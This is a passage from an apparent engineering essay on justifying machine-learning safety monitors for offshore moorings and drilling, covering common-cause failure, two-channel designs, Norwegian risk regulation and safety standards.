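All 27 programs were right more than 99 per cent of the time, 23 of them were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six never failed. Yet on some cases eight programs failed together. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one such case in the whole experiment would have been less than 1 in 5,000, even if every program had failed on 1 per cent of cases. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes the researchers' conclusion that their results reject independence at the 99 per cent confidence level for this particular problem.

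Knight and Leveson had suspected that even people working separately make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, such as boundary conditions. The students gave surprisingly similar answers to a questionnaire about which parts were hardest.

Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misrepresenting it. The students were mostly inexperienced and solved only one problem, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Burns and Littlewood point out in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* that voting among three versions still brought considerable benefits on average in the same experiment. But it is hard to know how much a particular set of versions will help.

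*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) makes this difficulty part of its case against measuring very low failure rates. It gives the example of three versions of a program that each fail on one input in a million and run once a second. The system fails when at least two versions are wrong. If the versions fail independently, each with probability p, the system's failure probability is about 3p² per input, or roughly one in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred per hour.

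Narrowing this range by testing takes many trials. Testers have to show that the two versions fail together no more often than the target for the whole system allows, which takes as much testing as showing that a single program meets the same target. Two mooring monitors with a claimed joint PFD of 0.0001 would still need the 29,956 failure-free trials from the earlier table.

Interest in the subject has revived because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. These would be valuable if they contained different mistakes, but versions from the same model may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

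### Two learned monitors from the same simulator

Training data is an extra source of common-cause failure in learned systems. The mooring monitor in the earlier worked example missed 1 per cent of the breaks its simulator covered and half of the 5 per cent the simulator left out, or 3.45 per cent of all breaks. If the company added a second monitor with the same miss rates, and the two failed independently, 0.0345², or about 0.12 per cent, of breaks would get past both.

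If the second monitor comes from the same simulator, however, both are weak in the same conditions. Even if their misses are independent within each set of conditions, the share of breaks that both miss is

0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.50² ≈ 0.0126,

or 1.26 per cent, ten times the first estimate. If both monitors miss the same half of the omitted breaks, the figure is at least 2.5 per cent, and the second monitor has achieved very little. A different type of neural network would not fix this. The second monitor needs different information, such as direct measurements of line tension.

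SafeLLM shows how a check can share the weakness of the thing it checks. It is a proposed assistant for offshore wind maintenance that uses a language model to read turbine alarms and recommend repairs. To detect invented answers, it asks the model the same question several times and flags answers that differ too much from the rest. This can catch random errors, but Walker and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier method of the same kind can fail when every answer contains the same invention. A second filter compares the recommended repair with a list of unsafe ideas that ChatGPT supplied, and the researchers tested this filter on sentences that ChatGPT had also written. They acknowledge that nobody had independently verified which sentences were safe.

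The chief executive mentioned earlier would like one AI agent to take over thousands of barrier logics. That would increase the risk, because one mistake in the agent could disable many barriers at once, instead of the single barrier a mistake normally disables when the logics are separate. Havtil has also found that companies often assess the risk of each AI system separately, without considering how the systems will work together.

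### A complex channel beside a simple one

Burns and Littlewood, building on work by Littlewood and John Rushby, describe a two-channel design that avoids having to estimate how often two programs fail together. Channel A is complex and does everything the operator wants, and the engineers claim only that it is fairly reliable. Channel B does only the critical part of the job and is so simple that engineers can argue, from analysis of its design, that it contains no faults. Either channel can trigger the safe response by itself.

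The engineers need two numbers. One is A's PFD. The other is the probability that the argument for B is wrong, so that B contains some fault after all. The result is

system PFD ≤ (PFD of A) × (probability that B is imperfect).

If A has a PFD of 0.001 and B has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, the system's PFD is at most 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

The multiplication is valid here, although it was not for two ordinary programs. If B fails on a demand, the demand was probably a hard one, so A is more likely to fail on it too. But whether B has a fault somewhere in its design does not depend on which demand arrives, so knowing about the fault gives no reason to think this demand is harder for A than any other. The formula is also cautious, because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

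In early kick detection, B could compare the flow of drilling fluid into and out of the well, and raise an alarm when the difference passes a fixed limit. A could be a learned system that checks many measurements for earlier signs of a kick. The formula applies here only under several conditions.

B's specification must cover the whole safety function. If a dangerous kick can stay below the limit, B will miss it even if it works exactly as specified. Burns and Littlewood treat such a mistake in the requirements as a common failure of both channels and leave it out of their calculation.

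The learned channel must not be able to suppress alarms from the simple channel, B. If the company uses the learned system to filter out B's "unnecessary" alarms, the crew hears an alarm only when both channels raise one, and the formula no longer applies.

Sensors and other hardware need separate treatment, because B's program may be perfect while its flow meter is broken. If the meter is broken on 10 per cent of demands, independently of A's failures, the bound in the example rises from 0.00001 to about 0.001 × 0.11 = 0.00011. If A uses the same meter, even that figure is too optimistic.

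Finally, the engineers' two estimates may be wrong for the same reason. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that they have misunderstood how kicks behave. If so, A's PFD is 0.0105 and B has a 10.5 per cent chance of being imperfect. Otherwise the figures are 0.0005 and 0.5 per cent. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the correct bound is

0.05 × 0.0105 × 0.105 + 0.95 × 0.0005 × 0.005 ≈ 0.000058,

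almost six times the simple product. Burns and Littlewood argue that the estimates can be independent in their own application, which concerns whether programs finish on time, because measurements support one channel and mathematical analysis the other. Engineers who used one simulator to justify both channels could not say the same.

Kroll and colleagues are wary of such calculations in general. They write that organisations often multiply the failure probabilities of components and then ignore the tiny result. The numbers may come from the manufacturer and usually assume proper maintenance. Accidents can also happen when every component works as intended. In one mid-air collision, a central question was whether pilots should follow an automatic warning system or could override its advice.

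Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system with two programs that turned the signals red whenever their results differed. A drilling rig with two channels, one learned and one simple, needs a similar rule for disagreements. The crew could stop and check the well whenever either channel raised the alarm. But the crew would then face false alarms from both channels, and after stopping for nothing many times, they may start looking for a way to switch one of the channels off.

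Kroll and colleagues do not oppose imperfect components. They cite research on organisations that stay safe despite unreliable technology by investigating small irregularities, valuing maintenance and having people cross-check each other. They add that redundancy creates coordination problems, so an extra channel also creates more work.

### What the learned channel adds

Someone who favours refusal could argue that the two-channel design permits learned systems only where they are unnecessary. Engineers who can build a good enough simple channel do not need the learned one to make the safety claim. Without such a channel, they cannot use the formula and have to justify the learned system on its own.

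This is mostly right, but it overlooks cases where the simple channel is good but not quite good enough. The earlier example needed a PFD of 0.001. Leaving hardware aside, a simple channel with a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect supports a PFD of only 0.01. Adding a learned channel with a PFD of 0.1 would lower the bound to the required 0.001. To support 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, engineers need only 29 representative trials without a miss. Even the mooring monitor that missed 3.45 per cent of breaks would be well within the 0.1 limit. Evidence that could never justify using the learned system alone may therefore be enough to justify using it alongside the simple channel.

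A learned system can also reduce demands on the simple channel. Suppose dangerous kicks would reach B's limit once in ten years, and B has a PFD of 0.001. The chance of an undetected kick is then 0.0001 a year. If the learned system warns of half of these kicks early enough for the crew to act first, the chance falls to 0.00005, provided that B is no more likely to fail on the rest. The company can benefit from this reduction without relying on it in its safety calculations. The gain disappears if the company then tests B so much less often that B's PFD doubles.

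Some jobs have no simple channel. For example, nobody can write a short, provable program that recognises corrosion in an underwater photograph. A learned system can still help an inspector, but if a single miss would be catastrophic, the company cannot use the two-channel design to justify dropping the inspector. Premise 5 applies fully to such cases.

Companies can choose how to monitor mooring lines. A tension sensor with a fixed alarm limit is close to a simple channel, and DNV GL intended Smart Mooring to replace such sensors. Suppose the sensors are not working 20 per cent of the time but otherwise catch every break, and a learned monitor misses 10 per cent of breaks for reasons unrelated to the sensor outages. If the yearly chance of a break is 2 per cent, the three possible arrangements compare as follows.

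| Arrangement | Undetected breaks per year | One in |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors only | 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 | 250 years |
| Learned monitor only | 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 | 500 years |
| Both | 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0004 | 2,500 years |

On these assumptions, a company that replaces its sensors with the monitor halves the number of undetected breaks and can truthfully call this an improvement. Keeping the sensors as well would cut the remaining number to a fifth. Under ALARP, the company should remove the sensors only if maintaining them would cost grossly more than that further reduction is worth.

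## Whether refusing is safer than deploying

If an owner refuses a machine-learning mooring monitor, the vessel keeps whatever arrangement it had before. That may be tension sensors (some of which no longer work), regular inspections by divers and underwater vehicles, or no monitoring at all, as on the vessel Maslin mentions. The argument for refusal depends on the unsupported assumption that the existing arrangement is at least as safe as using the new monitor.

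### What refusal leaves in place

DNV GL (2019) criticises both traditional ways to detect a broken line. It says that tension sensors fail early and that the watch circle, a ring the vessel should stay inside while all its lines are intact, is inaccurate and impractical. DNV GL was selling a competing product, which is a reason to discount its criticisms somewhat.

Inspection has its own risks. *Study on Mooring System Integrity Management for Floating Structures*, written for BSEE, the US offshore regulator, reports that divers or remotely operated vehicles do almost all inspections of permanent moorings, mostly by eye. It also mentions the danger to divers working beside a mooring that may move. A company that refuses a monitor and instead sends divers down more often moves some of the risk onto them.

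In Norway too, a company needs a reason to refuse a measure that would reduce risk. Under the regulation in Havtil's *Risk reduction principles*, a company must meet the minimum level of safety whatever the cost. It must then choose the solutions that give the best results, unless their cost is significantly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This resembles ALARP, but the regulations avoid that term because companies interpret it in different ways. *Integrated and unified risk management in the petroleum industry* (2018), a memorandum Havtil published under its former name, Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, adds that the industry's own standard emphasises a "reverse burden of proof", which means that a company that rejects a proposal for reducing risk has to show why.

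The memorandum's example is a subsea isolation valve, which can cut an installation off from the contents of its pipeline during an accident. The lack of such valves was one reason the 1988 Piper Alpha accident became so serious. Companies still often leave them out, on the grounds that no rule specifically requires them, such accidents are rare and the valves are expensive. The regulator does not insist on a valve in every case, but it wants companies to consider how weak the knowledge behind the low probability may be, and how much the valve would help in the worst case. Someone who favours learned monitoring can make the same argument for an extra detector.

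### The chief executive's "biggest risk"

Karl Johnny Hersvik, the chief executive of Aker BP, favours using AI to monitor safety barriers. In an interview in Havtil's *Artificial intelligence is also a risk factor* (2024), he says he sees no great risk in using AI and that the biggest risk is failing to use it.

His reasons are mainly commercial. He expects AI to divide companies into winners and losers, and describes a test in which AI agents repeated an investigation into the root cause of a problem. They reached the same answer as the company's staff in 97 per cent less time. This was one case, and the company already knew the answer. The test didn't measure how many broken mooring lines or gas leaks go unnoticed today.

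Hersvik is more guarded about safety than his slogan suggests. He accepts that companies cannot apply AI to everything, and names cyber security as the biggest risk in adopting it. He also believes that training on a limited, high-quality, verified dataset can greatly reduce the problem of systems mistaking dangerous events for harmless ones. The article calls these errors false positives, but they are missed failures. Verified data would prevent some of them, but a dataset with no incorrect records can still leave out the calm seas in which a monitor performs badly.

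A better case against refusal would compare the failures that people miss with and without the learned system.

### Fifty-nine trials instead of 2,995

Suppose a vessel's tension sensors miss 30 per cent of breaks because many of the sensors have stopped working. The owner is considering a learned monitor that may miss fewer than 5 per cent. By the trial-count formula, 59 representative breaks without a miss would support that claim with 95 per cent confidence. Nine would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that the monitor misses fewer breaks than the sensors, whereas a PFD of 0.001 required 2,995. An engineer who insists on all 2,995 before replacing the sensors is demanding far more of the monitor than the sensors achieve.

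At about two mooring incidents a year worldwide, collecting even 59 real breaks would take some 30 years if every affected vessel carried the monitor. Collecting nine incidents would take four and a half years on the same assumption, but 45 years if only one vessel in ten carried it.

Other sources of real breaks are of limited help. According to Oilfield Technology, about 34 mobile drilling units in the North Sea had roughly three mooring failures every two years. Including them would shorten the wait for 59 breaks to about 17 years, but these rigs move between wells and moor again at each one, so their breaks may differ considerably from those of a permanently moored vessel. DNV GL also cites an estimate that companies repaired or replaced 150 mooring lines between 2000 and 2013, or about 11 a year. However, a line replaced before it broke can't serve as a trial.

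The claim therefore still depends on simulation, but a comparison can hold with a much worse simulator than a PFD target would allow. If the monitor misses 1 per cent of simulated breaks and all breaks of kinds the simulator left out, it still beats the sensors as long as the omitted kinds make up less than 29 per cent of real breaks. To meet a PFD of 0.001, they could make up no more than one break in 1,000, even if the monitor caught all the others. A mistake that affects every simulated case, such as the wrong rope stiffness, could still invalidate the comparison.

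The present arrangement may also miss fewer than 30 per cent of breaks. A dead sensor often shows a blank or frozen reading, which prompts the crew to check that line by other means, but they get no such prompt when the monitor misses a break. If these checks caught two thirds of the breaks that the sensors missed, the present arrangement would miss only 10 per cent, and the monitor would need 29 trials without a miss to show that it was better.

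The owner could also repair the sensors. Lakshmi (2019), in *DNVGL*, quotes the company's estimate that its monitor costs half as much as fitting a tension monitoring system to an existing installation. A fair comparison therefore sets the monitor against working sensors at twice the price, as well as the broken ones already on board. Another alternative is more thorough inspection, which Ramrattan and Monferini, both of DNV GL, write could arguably have prevented some mooring failures.

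### Adding a monitor or replacing the sensors

According to Lakshmi, owners of existing vessels could install DNV GL's monitor instead of renewing failed sensors, and owners of new vessels could do without sensors.

The next table compares this with refusing the monitor and with using both. It assumes a 2 per cent yearly chance of a break, sensors that miss 30 per cent of breaks, and misses that are independent of each other. It also assumes that one undetected break in ten leads to a loss of $300 million, about the size of the Banff's. The figures are expected losses per year and exclude injuries and deaths.

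| Arrangement | If the monitor misses 5% | If the monitor misses 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors only | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Monitor only | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| Both | $9,000 | $90,000 |

Adding the monitor is better than refusing it in both columns. Replacing the sensors with it is much better than refusing it if the monitor works as advertised and much worse if it does not. Even with evidence so poor that the two columns seemed equally likely, an owner would expect to lose $165,000 a year after replacing the sensors, slightly less than with the sensors alone. But the owner would be accepting an even chance of making the vessel considerably less safe, probably without finding out for many years.

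The table also shows that, with the monitor on board, keeping the old sensors saves $21,000 a year if the monitor misses 5 per cent of breaks and $210,000 if it misses half. The sensors are valuable mainly as insurance against the 5 per cent figure being wrong, and a calculation that treats that figure as certain leaves this value out. If they cost $100,000 a year to maintain, removing them would appear to save money under that calculation, because they would cost almost five times what they save. The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway similarly says that a cost-benefit comparison of expected values is not enough to justify rejecting a safety measure.

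A fleet has another reason to keep its sensors. They tend to fail one at a time, on different vessels and for different reasons. If 50 vessels run the same version of a monitor, however, a mistake in it affects all 50.

### How an extra alarm can make a vessel less safe

If the monitor is added as an extra alarm and the crew keeps using the sensors and inspections exactly as before, the crew still learns of every break those methods detect, plus any that only the monitor detects. If the sensors and inspections miss a share m of breaks, and the monitor misses a share q of those, then together they miss a share mq, which is at most m.

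Detection can get worse only if people begin to do the old job less well. If the old arrangement's miss rate rises to m′, the vessel is worse off when

m′q > m.

If the sensors miss 30 per cent of breaks and an added monitor misses 5 per cent of those, the monitor cannot make detection worse, because even if the crew ignored the sensors completely, only 5 per cent of breaks would go undetected. If the existing arrangement misses only 1 per cent, adding the monitor makes detection worse once the crew's neglect pushes that rate above 20 per cent. An added monitor is therefore more likely to do harm on a well-run vessel than on a badly equipped one.

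The neglect can come from a crew that relies too much on the monitor, as participants did in the gauge-watching experiments, or from managers who cut inspections because they have the monitor.

False alarms from the monitor can make the crew distrust the sensors too. If the crew silences only the monitor, it has the same protection as it had without it. But suppose it ignores every alarm from the monitor and one in five from the sensors. The share of breaks without a response then rises from 30 to 44 per cent (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2). HSE lists alarm limits and user training among the things to settle when specifying a mooring failure detection system, and both matter more when the crew has two alarms to listen to. A false alarm can also put people in danger directly, for example if the company sends a diver to look at an intact line.

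This reasoning does not cover an added system that can act by itself. Investigators attributed the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, to a new system designed to push the aircraft's nose down if it risked stalling. The pilots had not been adequately trained to switch it off when it activated by mistake. The software was not a learned system, but the accidents show that adding a safeguard can create a new way to crash. Torleif Husebø of Havtil warns in *AI requires a holistic perspective* that AI for optimising drilling is only a small step from having a safety-critical effect.

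### Precaution in the Norwegian rules

A defender of refusal can object that nobody knows which column of the table is right, and that comparing expected losses hides this. Norway's definition of risk supports the objection. Havtil's *Risk reduction principles* defines risk as "the consequences of the activities, with associated uncertainty". By this definition, two detectors with the same estimated miss rate can carry different risks if one estimate comes from years of measurements and the other from an untested simulator. Havtil's Lootz concludes that AI requires more caution than traditional technology.

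To judge whether it meets a risk limit, a company can use a rule that the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway takes from the industry association. The company may consider the limit met if the estimated probability is within it and the knowledge behind the estimate is strong. If the knowledge is only moderate, the estimate must be within the limit by a large margin.

Suppose an owner's limit is one undetected break in 500 years. A learned monitor that misses 5 per cent of breaks would allow one in 1,000 years. If that estimate comes only from simulation, the knowledge behind it is weak and the monitor fails the test. But the sensors allow one in 167 years, so they fail too, however well the owner understands them. An owner that refuses the monitor and relies on the sensors alone has to repair enough of them to bring their miss rate down to 10 per cent.

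The memorandum also distinguishes the cautionary principle from the precautionary principle. Under the cautionary principle, if the consequences of an activity are serious or uncertain, the company must reduce the risk and the uncertainty or not pursue the activity. The precautionary principle is the special case where scientists do not understand what is going on, as with a new chemical whose long-term effects are unknown. A mooring monitor mostly raises ordinary uncertainty about how well it works, so the broader cautionary principle fits it better. That principle applies equally to producing oil with a third of the sensors dead, where the cautious decision might be to stop production until the sensors are repaired.

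When a company knows too little about the effects of a solution, the regulation requires it to choose solutions that reduce the uncertainty, and the wording does not favour old technology. Running the monitor beside working sensors would reduce the uncertainty, since the owner could investigate each disagreement between them. The owner would learn nothing by refusing the monitor. Replacing the sensors with it would remove the instrument that could have shown the monitor to be wrong. Havtil's *Risk reduction* provision also favours keeping both the sensors and the monitor, because it requires companies to choose the barriers that reduce risk most, judged individually and as a whole.

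Outside Norway, people disagree about what precaution means. The OECD's *The precautionary principle* says that no definition is universally accepted and that stronger versions require proof of safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* separates versions that guide action from versions that set standards of evidence. For moorings, a rule of action might be to choose the option with the least bad worst case. In the table, that option is using both systems, which has a worst case of $90,000 a year, compared with $180,000 for refusal and $300,000 for replacement. A standard of evidence might require better tests before the owner accepts the 5 per cent figure. That would be a good reason to keep the sensors, but it wouldn't show that the vessel is safer without the monitor.

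### When caution is only familiarity

In *A robust and defensible precautionary principle*, Randall (2012) recommends precaution for novel situations that create a chance of extraordinary harm. A learned monitor is novel, but the extraordinary harm here is a vessel adrift with torn risers, which storms and corroded chains can cause with or without a monitor.

In a discussion of energy technologies, the OECD argues that the central question is which choice would be the precautionary one. It gives the example of hydropower, which at first looked like an environmentally friendly source of electricity that also controlled floods. People lived with dams for a long time without knowing all the harm they did, and the damage to fish, marshland and river deltas became a major concern only later.

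It can be reasonable to prefer an old system because its owner may know how it fails, since people have tested it, investigated its failures and corrected the causes. Lootz and colleagues report that Norway's indicators of major accident risk improved steadily between 1991 and 2023, and argue that systematic learning from incidents contributed significantly. Established equipment benefits from that learning, and machine learning systems mostly do not yet. Knowing how a tension sensor fails gives an engineer a reason to trust it even if its average performance is mediocre, because the crew can better anticipate when it will fail.

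Preferring the old system is mere familiarity when nobody has counted the failures it misses. A vessel with a 2 per cent yearly chance of a line break has an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without one. A manager who says that the sensors have given ten years of good service may only be describing ten years in which no line broke. A vessel without sensors would probably have had the same record. Before relying on such a record, the owner should find out how many breaks occurred while the old system was in use and how many it reported. If there were no breaks, the record is no better evidence for the sensors than a brochure's untested claims are for the monitor.

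### Accident records

Accident records could in principle settle the matter by showing whether vessels with learned monitoring have had fewer mooring accidents, or fewer of the smaller failures that precede them. The mooring studies described earlier instead tested whether a monitor could recognise a break, usually a simulated one.

Norway's incident reports cannot yet show whether refusing is safer than deploying, because they contain no AI incidents. Lootz and colleagues add that nobody has investigated one in the industry, in Norway or abroad. Because there are no criteria for reporting AI incidents, a company might record a break that the software missed as a mooring incident, without mentioning the software. The lack of recorded incidents is therefore poor evidence that learned systems are safe. The benefits are just as hard to see, because nobody would have reported a break that a monitor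 detected early and the crew repaired. Lootz and colleagues mention incidents in transport, including some where drivers relied too much on Tesla cars to drive themselves. These show how over-reliance can cause harm, but judging whether such systems make driving safer would also require counting the accidents they prevented.

A direct comparison would be slow but could be informative. Suppose half of the world's 190 production vessels relied on sensors that miss 30 per cent of breaks, and the other half on monitors that miss 5 per cent. With the same 2 per cent yearly chance of a break, the vessels with sensors would have about six undetected breaks in ten years and those with monitors about one. That difference would be suggestive, though it could still arise by chance. Every operator would also have to record when each line broke and when the crew found out, even if the break did no damage.

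## What evidence would justify deployment

Accident records will not show for many years whether learned monitors make vessels safer, so an owner who wants one now must rely on other evidence. An engineer who advises against the monitor should be able to say what evidence would change that advice. If nothing could, the engineer is objecting to machine learning in general, and the owner learns nothing about this particular monitor.

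### Claims, evidence and doubts

Safety engineers usually organise the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the monitor reports at least 90 per cent of broken lines within 24 hours". Evidence, such as a test report, establishes a fact. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. If the monitor reports all 29 breaks in a simulation, that is evidence, but it supports a claim about performance at sea only with an argument that real breaks move the vessel as the simulated ones do.

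In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) call a doubt that could invalidate the case a "defeater". Some defeaters show that the evidence is too weak for the claim, for example because the simulator uses the wrong rope stiffness. Others contradict the claim directly, such as a real break that the monitor missed. One of their examples is a report that a system "passed N tests". Even an unreliable system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures along the way. The claim must therefore be that the system met N demands in a row without failing, and that the testers saw no other failures.

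Bloomfield and Rushby advise engineers to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe, for evidence e and claim c, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

A result near 1 means the evidence is strong, a result near 0 means it is worthless, and a negative result counts against the claim. Suppose the claim is that a mooring monitor works at sea. A working monitor would pass a test on its own training simulator with probability 0.95, but a faulty one might still pass with probability 0.80, because the test cannot expose mistakes in the simulator. The measure is 0.15/1.75, or about 0.09. Now suppose the engineers test the monitor on motion records from a vessel that lost a mooring line. If a working monitor would detect the break with probability 0.9 and a faulty one with probability 0.3, the measure is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. These probabilities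 are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to figures, but the comparison shows why one real break can be stronger evidence than another thousand from the same simulator.

A long case can also be weaker than it looks. If the main claim depends on 11 smaller ones, and the engineers are independently 95 per cent confident in each, their confidence in the main claim is 0.95¹¹, or 57 per cent. To be 90 per cent confident overall, they need about 99 per cent confidence in each. It may be better to make a weaker claim with more confidence. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, engineers who are 90 per cent confident that a system meets SIL 3 might, with some extra modelling, become 99 per cent confident that it is better than SIL 2.

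Lee and colleagues doubt that traditional safety cases suit AI. They argue that AI systems lack a full specification and a fixed design, and that developers discover a generative model's abilities only after training. The last problem hardly affects a mooring monitor, which has only one task.

### Technology qualification

Offshore companies already have a routine for approving unfamiliar equipment. Technology qualification is the documented process of showing that a new technology works reliably within stated limits. A widely used version is the recommended practice DNV-RP-A203, which DNV (2019) amended in 2021. The trade association behind Offshore Norge's *Recommended practice for qualification of new technology and barrier elements* applies similar steps to safety equipment:

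1. State what the technology is, what it is for and what it must achieve.
2. Identify which parts are new, so that the work concentrates on the greatest uncertainties.
3. List the ways it could fail and the risk from each.
4. Plan an analysis or test for each risk.
5. Carry out the plan and collect the evidence.
6. Compare the evidence with the requirements. If the technology falls short, modify it and repeat the relevant steps.

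DNV-RP-A203 grades a technology's novelty from 1 to 4. In a mooring monitor, the GPS receiver would probably get a 1, because offshore crews have used such receivers for decades. The learned model would probably get a 3 or 4. The engineers would then spend most of their time on the model and little on the receiver.

The method requires engineers to connect every test to a way the system could fail, so a vendor cannot simply offer whatever tests it already has. But DNV also wants the list of failure modes to be complete, which is much harder to achieve for a learned model than for a valve that can stick or leak.

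### Havtil's letter to the industry

In 2025 Havtil wrote directly to the companies it regulates, because its published advice on AI did not always reach the right people. During audits, its inspectors often met decision makers who knew little about how the rules applied to AI. The letter explains what the existing regulations, which do not depend on any particular technology, mean for AI, and it creates no new rules.

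A learned system in a barrier must meet the same requirements for reliability, availability, functionality, integrity, robustness and independence as any other system in that role. If the regulations require a fire and gas detection, emergency shutdown or process safety system to be independent, adding AI does not relax that requirement. This would presumably rule out a single learned system that both runs the process and decides when to shut it down.

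Havtil's interpretation of the rule on new technology is the most demanding part for a mooring monitor. It requires tests to represent the conditions of use and to cover failures, hazards and accidents as well as normal operation. A year of normal operation on a vessel whose lines all held would therefore not be enough. Nearly all the line breaks available for testing are simulated, so a company can hardly meet this requirement without showing that its simulator is realistic.

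The company must also document the data, training, testing and validation, including for systems it buys, and let the regulator see the documents. The display has to make the system's limitations and uncertainty easy to understand. The crew needs training and drills, and the software needs a maintenance programme to find and correct failures and biases.

Havtil does not set a miss rate or a number of trials. It says that in many cases the technology is not sufficiently documented and reliable, and that weak knowledge and high uncertainty call for the precautionary principle. The burden of proof stays with the company, so the lack of a number does little to help a company with poor evidence.

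### IEC 61508 and artificial intelligence

*Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a safety engineer's blog post for Analog Devices, reports that the published edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not recommend AI for fault correction above SIL 1 and advises neither for nor against it at SIL 1. This entry, one of many in a table of software design techniques, covers only AI used for fault correction. Engineers may still use a technique that is not recommended if they justify it in writing and the assessor agrees. Elsewhere, the standard suggests that AI could support supervisory actions in diverse channels, an idea close to the two-channel design.

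The 2010 advice still stands, but a new edition is close. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) gives 13 November 2026 as the voting deadline for part 1, on general requirements. IEC registered part 3, on software, for formal approval in June.

The new edition refers to three classes of AI technology from the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Engineers can develop and review class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has identified suitable methods for class III. A draft of part 1 that the British standards body BSI put out for comment covers class I, and class II if engineers also meet the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, but it doesn't cover class III software. BSI's draft of part 3, however, lists all three classes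 without that condition. Owners should wait for the final text before assuming that the standard covers a neural network.

TS 22440 is not finished. According to ISO/IEC, voting on a committee draft of its part on examples closed in April 2026. For now, engineers have TR 5469, which gives guidance but sets no requirements. Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts may still treat such a document as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done. According to slides from ISA (2024), a society of automation engineers, certification bodies are likely to ask for technical reports and specifications as well as full standards.

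The standard's strict development methods are hard to extend to AI. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. A team can therefore follow every recommended step and still produce a monitor that has learned to detect cargo. Ladkin adds that the standard's techniques do not handle software whose internal structure nobody can analyse, and that experts disagree about using statistical tests instead.

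### What the guidance covers

Three other documents address learned systems more directly. DNV published the recommended practice DNV-RP-0671 in 2023. The University of York's AMLAS method, from 2021, guides developers through an assurance case for a machine learning component. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024.

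| Guidance | What it asks for | What it leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNV-RP-0671 | Claims and evidence about the whole system, with updates during use | The acceptable failure rate | Active since September 2023 |
| AMLAS | An argument for each of six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment | The safety target, which comes from the wider system | Voluntary, 2021 |
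| IEC 61508 | Development methods that get stricter with each SIL | How to apply those methods to learned models | 2010 edition in force, third edition near approval |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Nothing binding, but a way to classify AI by technology and use | How much evidence is enough | Published January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements for AI in safety functions, for use with other safety standards | Final wording | Draft in 2026 |
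| EASA concept paper | Defined operating conditions, data that cover them, and evidence that performance holds on new data | The most advanced levels of automation | Guidance, 2024, with a consultation on formal provisions from late 2025 |

None of these documents gives an acceptable miss rate for a mooring monitor, so the owner has to work one out from the risk. The owner could use DNV-RP-A203 to organise the project, AMLAS to build the argument about the model, and EASA's approach to define the operating conditions. Only the IEC and ISO/IEC documents cover whether the result can count towards a SIL, and they are the least settled.

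### An evidence file for the mooring monitor

The next table lists what an owner should have before relying on a learned mooring monitor. The last column shows what is available today.

| Item | Contents | Available today? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of use | The vessel, moorings, cargo, seas and sensors the claim covers | Yes |
| Hazard analysis | The consequences of a missed break, a false alarm and a frozen display | Yes |
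| Required miss rate | The share of breaks that may go unreported by a deadline | Yes |
| Data on rare failures | Breaks of every line, in calm and rough seas, at all cargo levels | Mostly simulated |
| Withheld real events | Records of real breaks that the developers have never used | Very few |
| Behaviour outside the limits | "No answer" instead of "intact" | Yes for known limits, partly for unfamiliar conditions |
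| Independent fallback | Working tension sensors or another method with different weaknesses | Yes, at a cost |
| Trial without authority | Months of operation in which nobody relies on the output | Yes |
| Monitoring for drift | Regular checks of the inputs, predicted motion and response to test breaks | Partly |
| Re-approval | New tests after every change | Yes in simulation, rarely on real events |
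| Conditions for withdrawal | Figures at which the crew stops using the monitor | Yes |

Most of the missing evidence is about real breaks. An owner cannot get it by spending more on software, but sharing records with other owners would help.

### Setting the miss rate and testing it

The owner first has to define a miss. A useful definition might be "no alarm within 24 hours of the break". Under this definition, the crew has a deadline and each break counts only once.

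The required miss rate then depends on what other monitoring the lines have. Under the earlier limit of one undetected break in 500 years, and with a 2 per cent yearly chance of a break, a monitor working alone could miss up to 10 per cent of breaks. If it worked beside sensors that independently miss 30 per cent, it could miss up to a third. By the trial-count formula, the owner would need to test it on 29 representative breaks without a miss in the first case and eight in the second. Tightening the limit to one in 5,000 years would raise these numbers to 299 and 89.

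Real events can supply only a few of these trials. If several owners share records of five real breaks and the monitor detects all five, the result rules out only miss rates above 45 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Detecting ten out of ten would rule out miss rates above 26 per cent.

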